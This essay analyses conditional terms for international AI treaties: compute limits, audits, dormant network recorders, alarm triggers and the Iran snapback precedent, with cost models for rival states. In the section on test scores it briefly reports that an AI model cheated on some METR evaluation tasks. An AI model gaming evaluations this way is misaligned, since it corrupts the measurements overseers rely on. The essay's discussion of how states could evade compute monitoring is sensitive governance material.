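The companies' readiness to act on doubt is encouraging for a treaty, but they were risking much less than a state would. A false alarm meant losing money and some time, and they chose the safeguards and when to resume. A state would have to admit its rival's inspectors to secret sites on evidence no better than the companies had. If "cannot rule out" were the trigger, the state that expects slow AI progress would probably worry that every new model would set it off. Once the trigger was met, a state might also refuse to comply,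 for the reasons that made refusal attractive in the worked example.

Governments have begun to give the companies' promises some legal force. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The California law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But OpenAI says that some practices in its Preparedness Framework go beyond its legal obligations, so it is unclear whether a penalty would apply if it ignored the promise to halt. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

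## Draft AI agreements with conditional terms

Researchers have drafted international agreements that would be harder to abandon than a company's promises. Most of the drafts limit *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and large training runs are hard to hide.

The inspection clause in the worked example starts light and becomes stricter if a trigger fires. Most conditional terms in these drafts instead impose strict rules from the start, which governments relax if AI becomes safe enough. A state that expects slow AI progress would therefore bear most of the burden before learning whether its forecast was right.

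### Audits that can stop a model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". A developer that trained a model with more than a threshold amount of compute would have to let auditors examine the model, the company's security and its risk management. The proposal leaves the threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain and several other countries, which could also revise it later. Earlier proposals suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

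Under the proposed treaty, public auditors with access to a model's inner workings would test it at intervals during its development. If they found that it posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, governments would have to make sure its development paused. The treaty would need both the United States and China to join, and would ideally cover military models too.

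Scholefield and colleagues never define "conditional". Their provisions suggest it means that a developer may continue only as long as the audits go well. The pause is therefore a contingent term, triggered if the institutes find unacceptable risk. A state that expects slow progress might accept the pause because it expects few such findings. But it would have to open its largest models to audits from the first day, regardless of any forecast.

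The proposal is unclear about what happens if an audit is inconclusive. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would stop a model they had doubts about. It then says governments should pause a model if the institutes determine that it does pose such a risk, which would let the same model continue. An audit could easily be inconclusive, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide what to do with a model whose danger they could neither confirm nor rule out.

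Researchers disagree about which default is better. In the review, Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers provide evidence that their models are safe, though they accept that nobody can yet do this fully. A state that expects a fast takeoff would probably side with Miotti and Wasil, while one that expects a slow takeoff would probably side with Righetti.

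The choice of judge is also a problem. An institute may get close access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. If the United States feared a covert Chinese gain, it would have to rely on Chinese officials to test the models and report it, and China would likewise rely on American officials. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could inspect sites to reduce suspicion, but its inspectors would still need a way to check the test results.

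### A halt that two governments could revise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, mainly by limiting training.

| Training | Rule |
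|---|---|
| A new model, over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Anything permitted above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Anything below 10²² operations | No approval needed |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours for 10²⁴. The top limit of 10²⁴ is lower than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so developers could not repeat some of the training they had already done.

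Limits like these go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ run with a 10²² run, which would not need approval. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and lets the parties change the limits.

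A technical body would test models trained within the limits and propose revisions to those limits. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve them. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would hold a review conference every three years.

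If the two governments disagreed, the existing limits would stay. This stops either from loosening the halt alone, but it also lets either block a tighter limit after the 30 days. The block might come sooner, because the draft separately gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. A state that expects a fast takeoff would worry about this, since a better training method could very quickly make the limits too loose.

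The draft also includes two terms that depend on signs of danger. The technical body could pause an approved training run if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase the draft does not define. The council could order an inspection of a suspected site, given credible information about dangerous AI work there, and the host would have to allow the inspection within 24 hours.

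Such an inspection comes close to what the fast-expecting state in the worked example wants, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits, but its 15-country council can order an inspection by majority vote, so an accused state could not block one by itself. However, a state worried about false alarms would find it hard to accept that a majority of other governments could send inspectors into its most secret sites up to 20 times a year.

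### Ending the halt

The halt would have no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it. Researchers might need a multi-year record of solving problems in *alignment*, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts might also have to agree that alignment methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, as well as an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

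These conditions are offered as possibilities, and the article on duration does not mention them. Even if researchers met every condition, the halt would end only if the United States and China agreed to amend the treaty. A state that had always expected slow progress could not point to a test that its rival had promised to accept.

Leaving would be difficult too. A state could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other states could still sabotage or attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These rules would reassure a state that feared a sudden race, but a state that came to think the danger was exaggerated would have almost no way to leave.

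Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they do not wait for a capability trigger because nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive inspection. While governments waited, chips would also spread and governments might build secret facilities. The website version acknowledges that some states may prefer smaller steps that preserve the option to halt later, but advises against this because the danger may not become clear in time.

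This is a serious objection to the clause in the worked example. If the clause is triggered by a capability that inspectors can recognise only in a finished model, it may leave little or no warning time. But only someone who already thinks the danger could be close will find the argument persuasive. A state that expects decades of gradual progress would see many chances to stop later, and would count each year of the halt as a loss of AI's benefits.

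### Seven ways to relax a limit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when governments should loosen a limit on training compute, and compares seven kinds of condition on four criteria. An *accurate* condition is met only when the danger has fallen, and a *verifiable* one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom a condition leaves each state to change course and how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

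| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
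| A condition to be specified later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It is the only condition that scores high for accuracy, but governments would find it harder to verify than a date. Some of the other conditions would be easy to manipulate. For example, a state that wanted to keep the limits could cause AI incidents on purpose, or refuse to join a global project that could not go ahead without it.

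Even a careful safety test can give the wrong result. Finke describes one in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers let anyone try, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had made the first result its condition for relaxing limits would have relaxed them too soon.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that the signatories think AI is about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care less about accuracy and more about the other three.

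Some invented scores show how much the order of the criteria matters. If high counts as 3 points, medium as 2 and low as 1, and the four criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points and a fixed time limit gets 19. A less worried state might put sovereignty first, then verifiability, precedent and accuracy. With the same weights in that order, a fixed time limit comes first with 24 points and progress in preparedness gets 19. So two states that disagreed about the danger would probably also disagree about how to end the treaty.

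Finke also reviewed nine treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets particular criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly describe how a state can leave. Individual obligations can be more flexible. For example, the Montreal Protocol allowed its parties to cancel a planned cut after reviewing the evidence. Negotiators would therefore have better precedents for making one AI obligation conditional than for writing a treaty that ends automatically once the danger has passed.

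International law provides a partial substitute for conditional terms. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties can end a treaty if they all consent. One party can also try to withdraw because circumstances have fundamentally changed, but normally only if the parties did not foresee the change. A clause about a fast takeoff would show that they had foreseen one, so it would probably rule out withdrawal on that ground. This gives the two states another reason to specify in the treaty what each may do if a takeoff occurs.

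### A fixed term and a new decision

Since nobody yet knows what would make AI safe enough, Finke recommends postponing that question. Governments would limit training compute for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes human control. If the parties had not accepted any conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the treaty for two more years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

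In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the limits continue if the two governments cannot agree. Finke's plan appears to require everyone's consent for an extension, so the limits would lapse without it. Deadlock is quite possible, because Finke expects some signatories to believe in the danger more strongly than others. For that reason, Finke's plan gives the parties, not the new organisation, the final decision on the conditions.

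Companies that expected the limit to lapse on its end date could also spend the fifth year buying chips and preparing large training runs. A state that expected a fast takeoff might then face a more dangerous race in the sixth year than the one it signed the treaty to avoid.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued for temporary agreements in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). Governments often cannot tell in advance how a treaty will divide its benefits, and they may refuse to sign if a bad bargain could last forever. A fixed term lets them see how the treaty works and then renegotiate. Renegotiating is worth the trouble only if they are very uncertain at the start and can expect to learn a lot before the term ends.

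Koremenos's main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. West Germany, Italy and some other countries without nuclear weapons were reluctant to give them up permanently on terms they had not yet tried. The compromise was a term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

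In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested the argument on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. Governments that faced more uncertainty were more likely to choose a fixed term. This supports the idea that governments use fixed terms to manage uncertainty, but it does not show that they would otherwise have refused to sign. A researcher also has to judge how uncertain the governments were, which is difficult from outside.

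The nuclear treaty's voting rule would be hard to copy. Like the Montreal Protocol's, it would give each side a veto if only two states took part. If China and all the members of NATO signed, as Finke assumes, NATO's 32 countries could outvote China every time, and China would be unlikely to agree to that. The nuclear treaty's text also allowed the 1995 conference only to choose between kinds of extension, not to end the treaty, so reluctant signatories had a chance to reconsider without any guarantee of release.

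Koremenos's argument also depends on what the parties can learn. Over 25 years, governments could see how nuclear inspections worked and which countries acquired weapons. But a cap on training compute would prevent developers from building the systems that would show whether takeoff is fast. After five years, the two states might know much more about inspection and AI safety but hardly any more about takeoff. Without the cap, they could watch AI develop, but a fast takeoff might happen before the next meeting.

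In the worked example, the slow-expecting state preferred no treaty to intrusive inspection, and a short term alone would not persuade it to sign. Five years of inspection would burden it less than twenty, but by its own forecast it would still be better off without the treaty in each of those years. It would need another reason to sign, such as a good chance of better terms afterwards.

Finke's four-month notice period is meant for a threat from outside the treaty. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond if another country began to build one. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice. Four months would give much less protection against another signatory, which could prepare in secret before giving notice. The institute's 12-month period is safer against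 that risk, particularly because a departing state would have to give up its chips first.

### Drafts for governments that already agree

None of these three drafts sets different terms for a fast and a slow takeoff. Finke assumes that the signatories are similarly worried about AI and expect similar economic benefits from it. This assumption is reasonable for a paper about how to end a treaty that governments have already chosen to sign, but it leaves out the disagreement that might stop them from signing.

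The institute's draft requires still more agreement, because its preamble has the parties declare their alarm that superintelligence would "lead to the deaths of all people". A government that thought superintelligence was decades away, or impossible, would find it hard to sign such a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt could also attract governments worried about unemployment, misuse or war, and such governments might accept the limits if the preamble were milder.

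Scholefield and colleagues' proposal leaves more room for different forecasts, because the parties would have to agree on a threshold and a system of audits but not on when AI will become dangerous. The institutes would still have to agree on what level of risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues also acknowledge that a treaty may have to wait until the public and policymakers see the risk differently. In the meantime, their proposal would require companies to report harm caused by AI, partly to build support for stronger measures.

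All three drafts mainly address dangers that AI poses to everyone. Two governments could agree completely about those dangers and still disagree about whether a secret lead of a few months would let one dominate the other. They would then want different inspections even if they wanted the same limits on training.

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their halt, which they present as a possibility, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs, before negotiating limits. A state that expects slow progress could accept the early steps and give up little. But the route depends on governments becoming more worried, and no event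 would oblige them to take the next step. A state that expects a fast takeoff could not be sure that the inspections it wanted would begin in time.

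## A conditional inspection clause for AI, tested against both beliefs

The clause below fills the gap in those drafts by pairing light inspection for a slow takeoff with intrusive inspection for a fast one. It is an illustration with invented limits and dates, and no government has proposed it.

| Part of the clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| From the first day | Each state declares every site with more than 1,000 advanced AI chips and lets inspectors count the chips twice a year. The other state's engineers fit recorders to the site's network links, and the records stay sealed. |
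| Trigger | Either state gives notice that the other has withheld a required report or switched off a recorder, that it has evidence of an undeclared site, or that AI systems now do most of the research at a leading developer in either country. |
| Opening the records | Both states unseal their records within a week. |
| Sending inspectors in | A panel with equal numbers from each state has 30 days to rule that the alarm was false. If it does not, inspectors enter undeclared and secret sites in both countries within another 30 days. They leave after six months if they have found nothing, but may return after a new alarm. |
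| Loosening | After five years without an alarm, visits fall to one a year and the recorders come out of sites with fewer than 10,000 chips. |

The recorders are *dormant equipment*, which runs from the start but reveals almost nothing to the other state until there is an alarm. They appeal to the state that expects fast AI progress mainly because it would not have to wait for engineers to build and install equipment during a crisis, and it could check what its rival had been doing before the alarm as well as after.

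The state that expects slow AI progress should find inspection light for as long as its forecast holds. It also gets some relief on a fixed date, and its rival cannot veto that relief. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the worst dangers of AI should want governments to have the means to monitor and stop it, because the same means would help against terrorism and instability. A government might accept sealed recorders for those reasons even if it doubted that anyone would ever open them.

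### What inspectors could have ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspectors' visits to declared data centres as feasible now, but points out that they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Counting chips during a visit gives little idea of how they are used between visits. Monitoring that use requires equipment, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give rough estimates of how long different kinds would take to be ready.

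| Measure | Time before inspectors could rely on it |
|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | None |
| Devices that measure chips' power use or data traffic | Months to years to mass-produce |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including the time they take to replace old ones |

The quicker devices are also easier to fool. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, training a model uses about 40% of a chip's capacity and running a finished model uses about 20%. A government could therefore disguise training as ordinary use by halving its speed. It would need twice the time or twice the chips, but it may accept that for a decisive advantage.

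*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check on large AI projects. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These are the closest to ready, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, and states could probably get around all three until researchers have made much more progress.

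The published design closest to the sealed recorders is by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It works as follows:

1. A tap on a data centre's network link copies the traffic and turns it into *hashes*. A hash is a short digital fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the traffic from it, but it no longer matches if anyone alters the traffic.
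2. The other state receives only the hashes. The host keeps the traffic.
3. The other state can later pick hashes at random and require the host to produce the matching traffic in a sealed room inside the data centre.
4. Computers in that room, some trusted by each side, repeat the work to see whether it was what the host had declared. Only an agreed verdict leaves the room.

A host that had deleted or changed its records would fail the check, so the recorders could expose a violation months later. The host can also copy everything the tap sends out to make sure it contains only hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar approach, which monitors a whole cluster of chips at its link to the outside world.

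Cankaya wants engineers to be able to install the system in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that is less than $1 billion and ideally less than $100 million. These are targets for a design that Cankaya is still asking experts to criticise, so the month or two that the clause allows for everything after an alarm is hoped for rather than measured.

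A hash mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a software fault or a cosmic ray. Cankaya warns that a treaty would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating, but that a cheat could pass off violations as faults if governments excused every one. The clause therefore requires the records to be opened before anyone enters a secret laboratory, and gives the panel a month to find an innocent explanation.

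Governments could start testing such equipment without a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement in case AI capabilities start to grow rapidly.

### Which events should count as an alarm

The best trigger would be easy for the other state to see, hard to manipulate, and early. The table gives rough judgements of five candidates.

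| Trigger | Can the other state see it? | How could a state manipulate it? | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a capability test | Only if it can test the best model | By hiding the model or making it do badly | Short, because the model already exists |
| Computing power | Yes at large sites, poorly at small ones | By dividing work among small sites | Months, but less as training becomes more efficient |
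| Acceleration of AI research | Hardly at all from outside | By choosing a flattering measure | Short, because progress is already speeding up |
| Serious incident | Often, if it harms outsiders | By concealing or staging one | Unpredictable |
| Refusal of information | Yes, at once | By lying instead of refusing | As long as the requests are early |

Computing power is the most promising physical sign. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that the buildings and machines are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. In little more than a day, a site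 of that size could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow for training a new model.

Finding chips through their owners is not much easier. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI located the data centres housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

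New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-speed memory they need, and one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors who knew how many chips had left the factory could notice if some never arrived at a declared site, perhaps before a hidden data centre was running. If dangerous training comes to need far fewer chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to keep working but finding hidden sites to become impractical.

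The clause leaves out serious incidents because an AI system can do a lot of damage without giving any state a lead, and leads can also arise without incidents. But an incident would be a good reason to ask for information, and refusing to provide it would count as an alarm.

The clause includes acceleration of AI research because it is closest to what the state that expects fast progress fears. But the panel would have to rely on staff interviews and the developers' own records, and the two states could easily disagree about what counts as most of the research. For these reasons, acceleration is better as a backup than as the main trigger.

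Refusal is the most useful of the five because outsiders can see it without knowing anything about the secret. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as they do under nuclear agreements, and that a treaty can also make refusal itself a violation. Britain, France and the United States had to improvise such a rule against Japan in 1938. If the treaty already contained the rule, the panel would need to decide only whether a report had arrived or a recorder was working, which is far easier than deciding whether a rival had made a breakthrough.

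The state that expects slow progress would worry that its rival might keep asking for more information in the hope of being refused. The treaty should therefore list the reports each state must submit, and allow perhaps two weeks to repair a recorder or correct an honest mistake. A dishonest state could also use those two weeks, but it would gain little if the gap appeared in the records.

### Why the clause does not use a test score

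A test score can depend heavily on how the test is scored, even though it looks more objective than a panel's opinion. METR measures the length of task an AI model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In June 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a figure of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust. If a treaty set the trigger at 40 hours, a working week, each state could pick a figure that supported its side.

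The highest of those figures is about 24 times the lowest. If task length doubles every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A dispute over how to treat cheating could therefore use up more time than most forecasts of a fast takeoff allow.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing its memory. If negotiators had set the inspection trigger at 80% without specifying the software, states could have disagreed about whether the model had reached it. If they had specified the standard software, a developer could have improved its own software without changing the official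 score.

A test can also stop being useful before a treaty is ready. When Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of that tier. About 14 months later, Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch had meanwhile replaced the problem set with a corrected version. If a treaty had relied on the test, two rival governments would have had to agree to that correction.

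A treaty could avoid a fixed score by letting its panel choose new tests each year and weigh the results together. That would keep the tests current, but it would give the panel more discretion and the states more to argue about. It also would not help if a state never submitted its best model.

### Whether the alarm comes early enough

An alarm is useful only if

warning time > time to settle disputes + time to install inspection.

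Even this is a minimum, because inspectors then need time to find something and the threatened state needs time to respond. If the states take two months to settle a dispute and twelve to install equipment, they need at least 14 months' warning, compared with two months under the illustrative clause.

In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold rise in a year. At that rate, if a model could manage two days of skilled work when the alarm sounded, its successors could manage more than three working weeks by the time the equipment was running twelve months later. Over a three-year wait for secure processors, the same trend would mean a 512-fold rise, though extrapolating that far is unreliable. Task length is only a rough guide to power, but it suggests how out of date an inspection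 plan could become while engineers were still fitting the equipment.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a similar condition from a model of two countries that have agreed to pause AI development when one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day of the pause, because it learns a lot from the leader's work and has less left to learn as the gap closes. In the model, however, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a follower that waited a year before cheating would need only 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to notice cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither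 country's AI had visibly improved.

In Gan's main example, both countries can find the agreement worth keeping until month 18.9 if the leader can restart immediately, but only until month 14.8 if restarting is delayed by one month, and month 10.9 if it is delayed by two. Rivals that are closer together have even less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day.

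Gan chose the values that each country puts on winning, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In its main example, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting, so cheating would help the follower only if it could use a temporary lead.

Imperfect inspection can still discourage cheating. At the start of Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating a bad gamble. This may not reassure the fast-expecting state, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Still, Gan's example suggests that a treaty does not need the 98% detection rate in the opening example, which ignored deterrence.

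Gan's result is a problem for the part of the clause that loosens inspection after five quiet years. If computing power keeps growing, a secret project could catch up faster in year six than in year one, and the states would need better monitoring. The clause therefore cuts visits but keeps the recorders at large sites. The states could also tie the loosening to the total number of chips. The state that expects slow progress would like that less, because it would lose the certainty of a fixed date.

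### A default that restored sanctions on Iran

Under the clause, inspectors go in unless the panel rules that the alarm was false. The UN Security Council used a similar default, known as *snapback*, when it endorsed Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six major powers. Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Council lifted sanctions. If Iran broke the agreement, one of its friends on the Council might veto new sanctions, so the drafters made the old ones return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

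Under Resolution 2231, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) explains. Any of the five permanent members could veto that vote. Britain, France or the United States could therefore bring sanctions back even if most of the Council objected.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the mechanism in August 2025, alleging that Iran had not kept its commitments, according to UN coverage of a later Council meeting. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Nixes Resolution to Halt Reimposition of Sanctions Against Iran* (2025). A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, as Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks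 China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported.

The sanctions were due to return on the evening of 27 September. They included an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium and a global freeze on assets, according to RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025).

Russia and China did not accept this. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain by breaking their own commitments and imposing national sanctions (Security Council Report, 2025). Russia's ambassador also accused the Europeans of skipping the agreement's procedure for settling disputes (UN News, 2025). In December the two countries were still arguing that the resolution had expired in October and that the sanctions had never returned (Iran International, *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*).

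The default did what its drafters wanted, since a divided Council could not stop the sanctions from formally returning. Such a default would be even more useful in a treaty between two states, where each can veto any joint decision. But the snapback did not make Russia or China apply the sanctions. Governments that accepted it could still enforce the sanctions themselves, much as the naval powers could build larger ships without Japan's help. Inspection, by contrast, requires the host's cooperation, so an inspector cannot enter a laboratory if the host says the alarm is invalid.

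Dormant equipment reduces this problem but does not remove it. A host could still disconnect the recorders or refuse to unseal its records, but the other state would know within hours, because the hashes would stop or the deadline would pass. It could then resume its own AI programme.

The dispute over Iran also suggests that an AI treaty should state in advance whether a government that has broken its own obligations may still raise an alarm, and whether the parties must first try to settle the dispute. CGTN says the Iran agreement allowed 35 days for its dispute procedure. Adding the 30 days before sanctions returned makes 65 days, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to grow by nearly half at the current rate. The inspection clause saves time by opening the records while the panel is still deliberating. Its panel can also act on notice from either state, unlike the panel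 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on.

An expiry date can also tempt a state to use a right before losing it. The Europeans had other reasons to act, but they did so less than two months before Resolution 2231 was due to lapse, which would have ended their right to restore sanctions. Under the AI clause, the fast-expecting state might similarly raise a doubtful alarm just before the five years ended. An alarm opens both countries' laboratories, which would discourage this. The treaty could also reduce the temptation by letting the state keep the recorders for another year if it had a specific concern.

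The threat of snapback may have influenced Iran before the sanctions returned. On 9 September, less than two weeks after the European notice, Iran signed an agreement with international inspectors that covered all its nuclear facilities, according to UN coverage of the Council's debate. Supporters of the extension cited this as a reason to wait. The timing is consistent with a default producing concessions, but Iran may have signed for other reasons, and the agreement did not satisfy the Europeans.

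### What dormant equipment changes for each state

In the worked example, both states used the same missed-alarm rate, m. In practice they would expect different rates, because an alarm that comes too late counts as missed, and the state that expects a faster takeoff expects less warning. With no false alarms, that state would reject the clause if m were above about 0.83. A state that expects a fast enough takeoff could reject a clause meant to protect it because it thinks the inspectors would arrive too late.

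The next table gives invented forecasts of how much warning the states would have if a covert gain really would be decisive. In every forecast, a fifth of the covert projects would be hidden so well that they would never set off an alarm.

| Warning time | Fast-expecting state | Slow-expecting state |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 20% | 20% |
| Less than 2 months | 10% | 2% |
| 2 to 14 months | 55% | 18% |
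| More than 14 months | 15% | 60% |

If engineers install the equipment only after an alarm, the states need 14 months. The fast-expecting state then expects to miss 85% of real dangers, and the slow-expecting state expects to miss 40%. If the equipment is already installed but dormant, they need two months, and the expected miss rates fall to 30% and 22%.

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10% and the equipment costs each state 1 in money, inconvenience and risk to its secrets, whether or not an alarm sounds. The formulas from the worked example then give these expected costs.

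| | Fast-expecting state | Slow-expecting state |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 20 | 7.75 |
| Equipment installed after an alarm | 20.8 | 4.55 |
| Dormant equipment | 15.2 | 5.28 |

Both states sign if the treaty includes the dormant recorders, but the fast-expecting state refuses to sign without them. The slow-expecting state would prefer a treaty without the recorders, which would reduce its loss by 0.73. Because its rival won't accept that treaty, it must choose between a loss of 5.28 with the recorders and a loss of 7.75 with no treaty.

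The slow-expecting state would accept the recorders if their burden on it were below about 3.5. The example assigns light inspection a burden of 2, so on these numbers the state would tolerate equipment that is quite a nuisance. A government that thought the recorders might leak its best model to a rival would put the burden far higher and refuse. Much therefore depends on whether engineers can show that a design like Cankaya's protects the host's secrets.

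The recorders also lower the false-alarm rate that the slow-expecting state could tolerate, from about 44% to 36%, because they use up part of its gain from the treaty. They might also produce false alarms themselves whenever a hash failed to match.

Opening the records first could more than make up for this. In the worked example, a false alarm costs 10 because it brings in intrusive inspectors. Suppose unsealing the records costs 1 and settles seven in ten false alarms, so that inspectors go in only for the other three. The average cost of a false alarm then falls from 10 to 4. Even with a false-alarm rate of 30%, the slow-expecting state's expected cost would be about 5.5, well below its cost with no treaty.

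The fast-expecting state would want to know how often the records might clear a guilty rival. Recorders at declared sites cannot reveal work at a hidden one, where a government that planned to cheat would probably do so. Even with the equipment in place and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the fast-expecting state would refuse to sign if it expected to miss more than 70% of real dangers. It would therefore care at least as much about tracking new chips from the factory as about the recorders, and might insist that the treaty include both.
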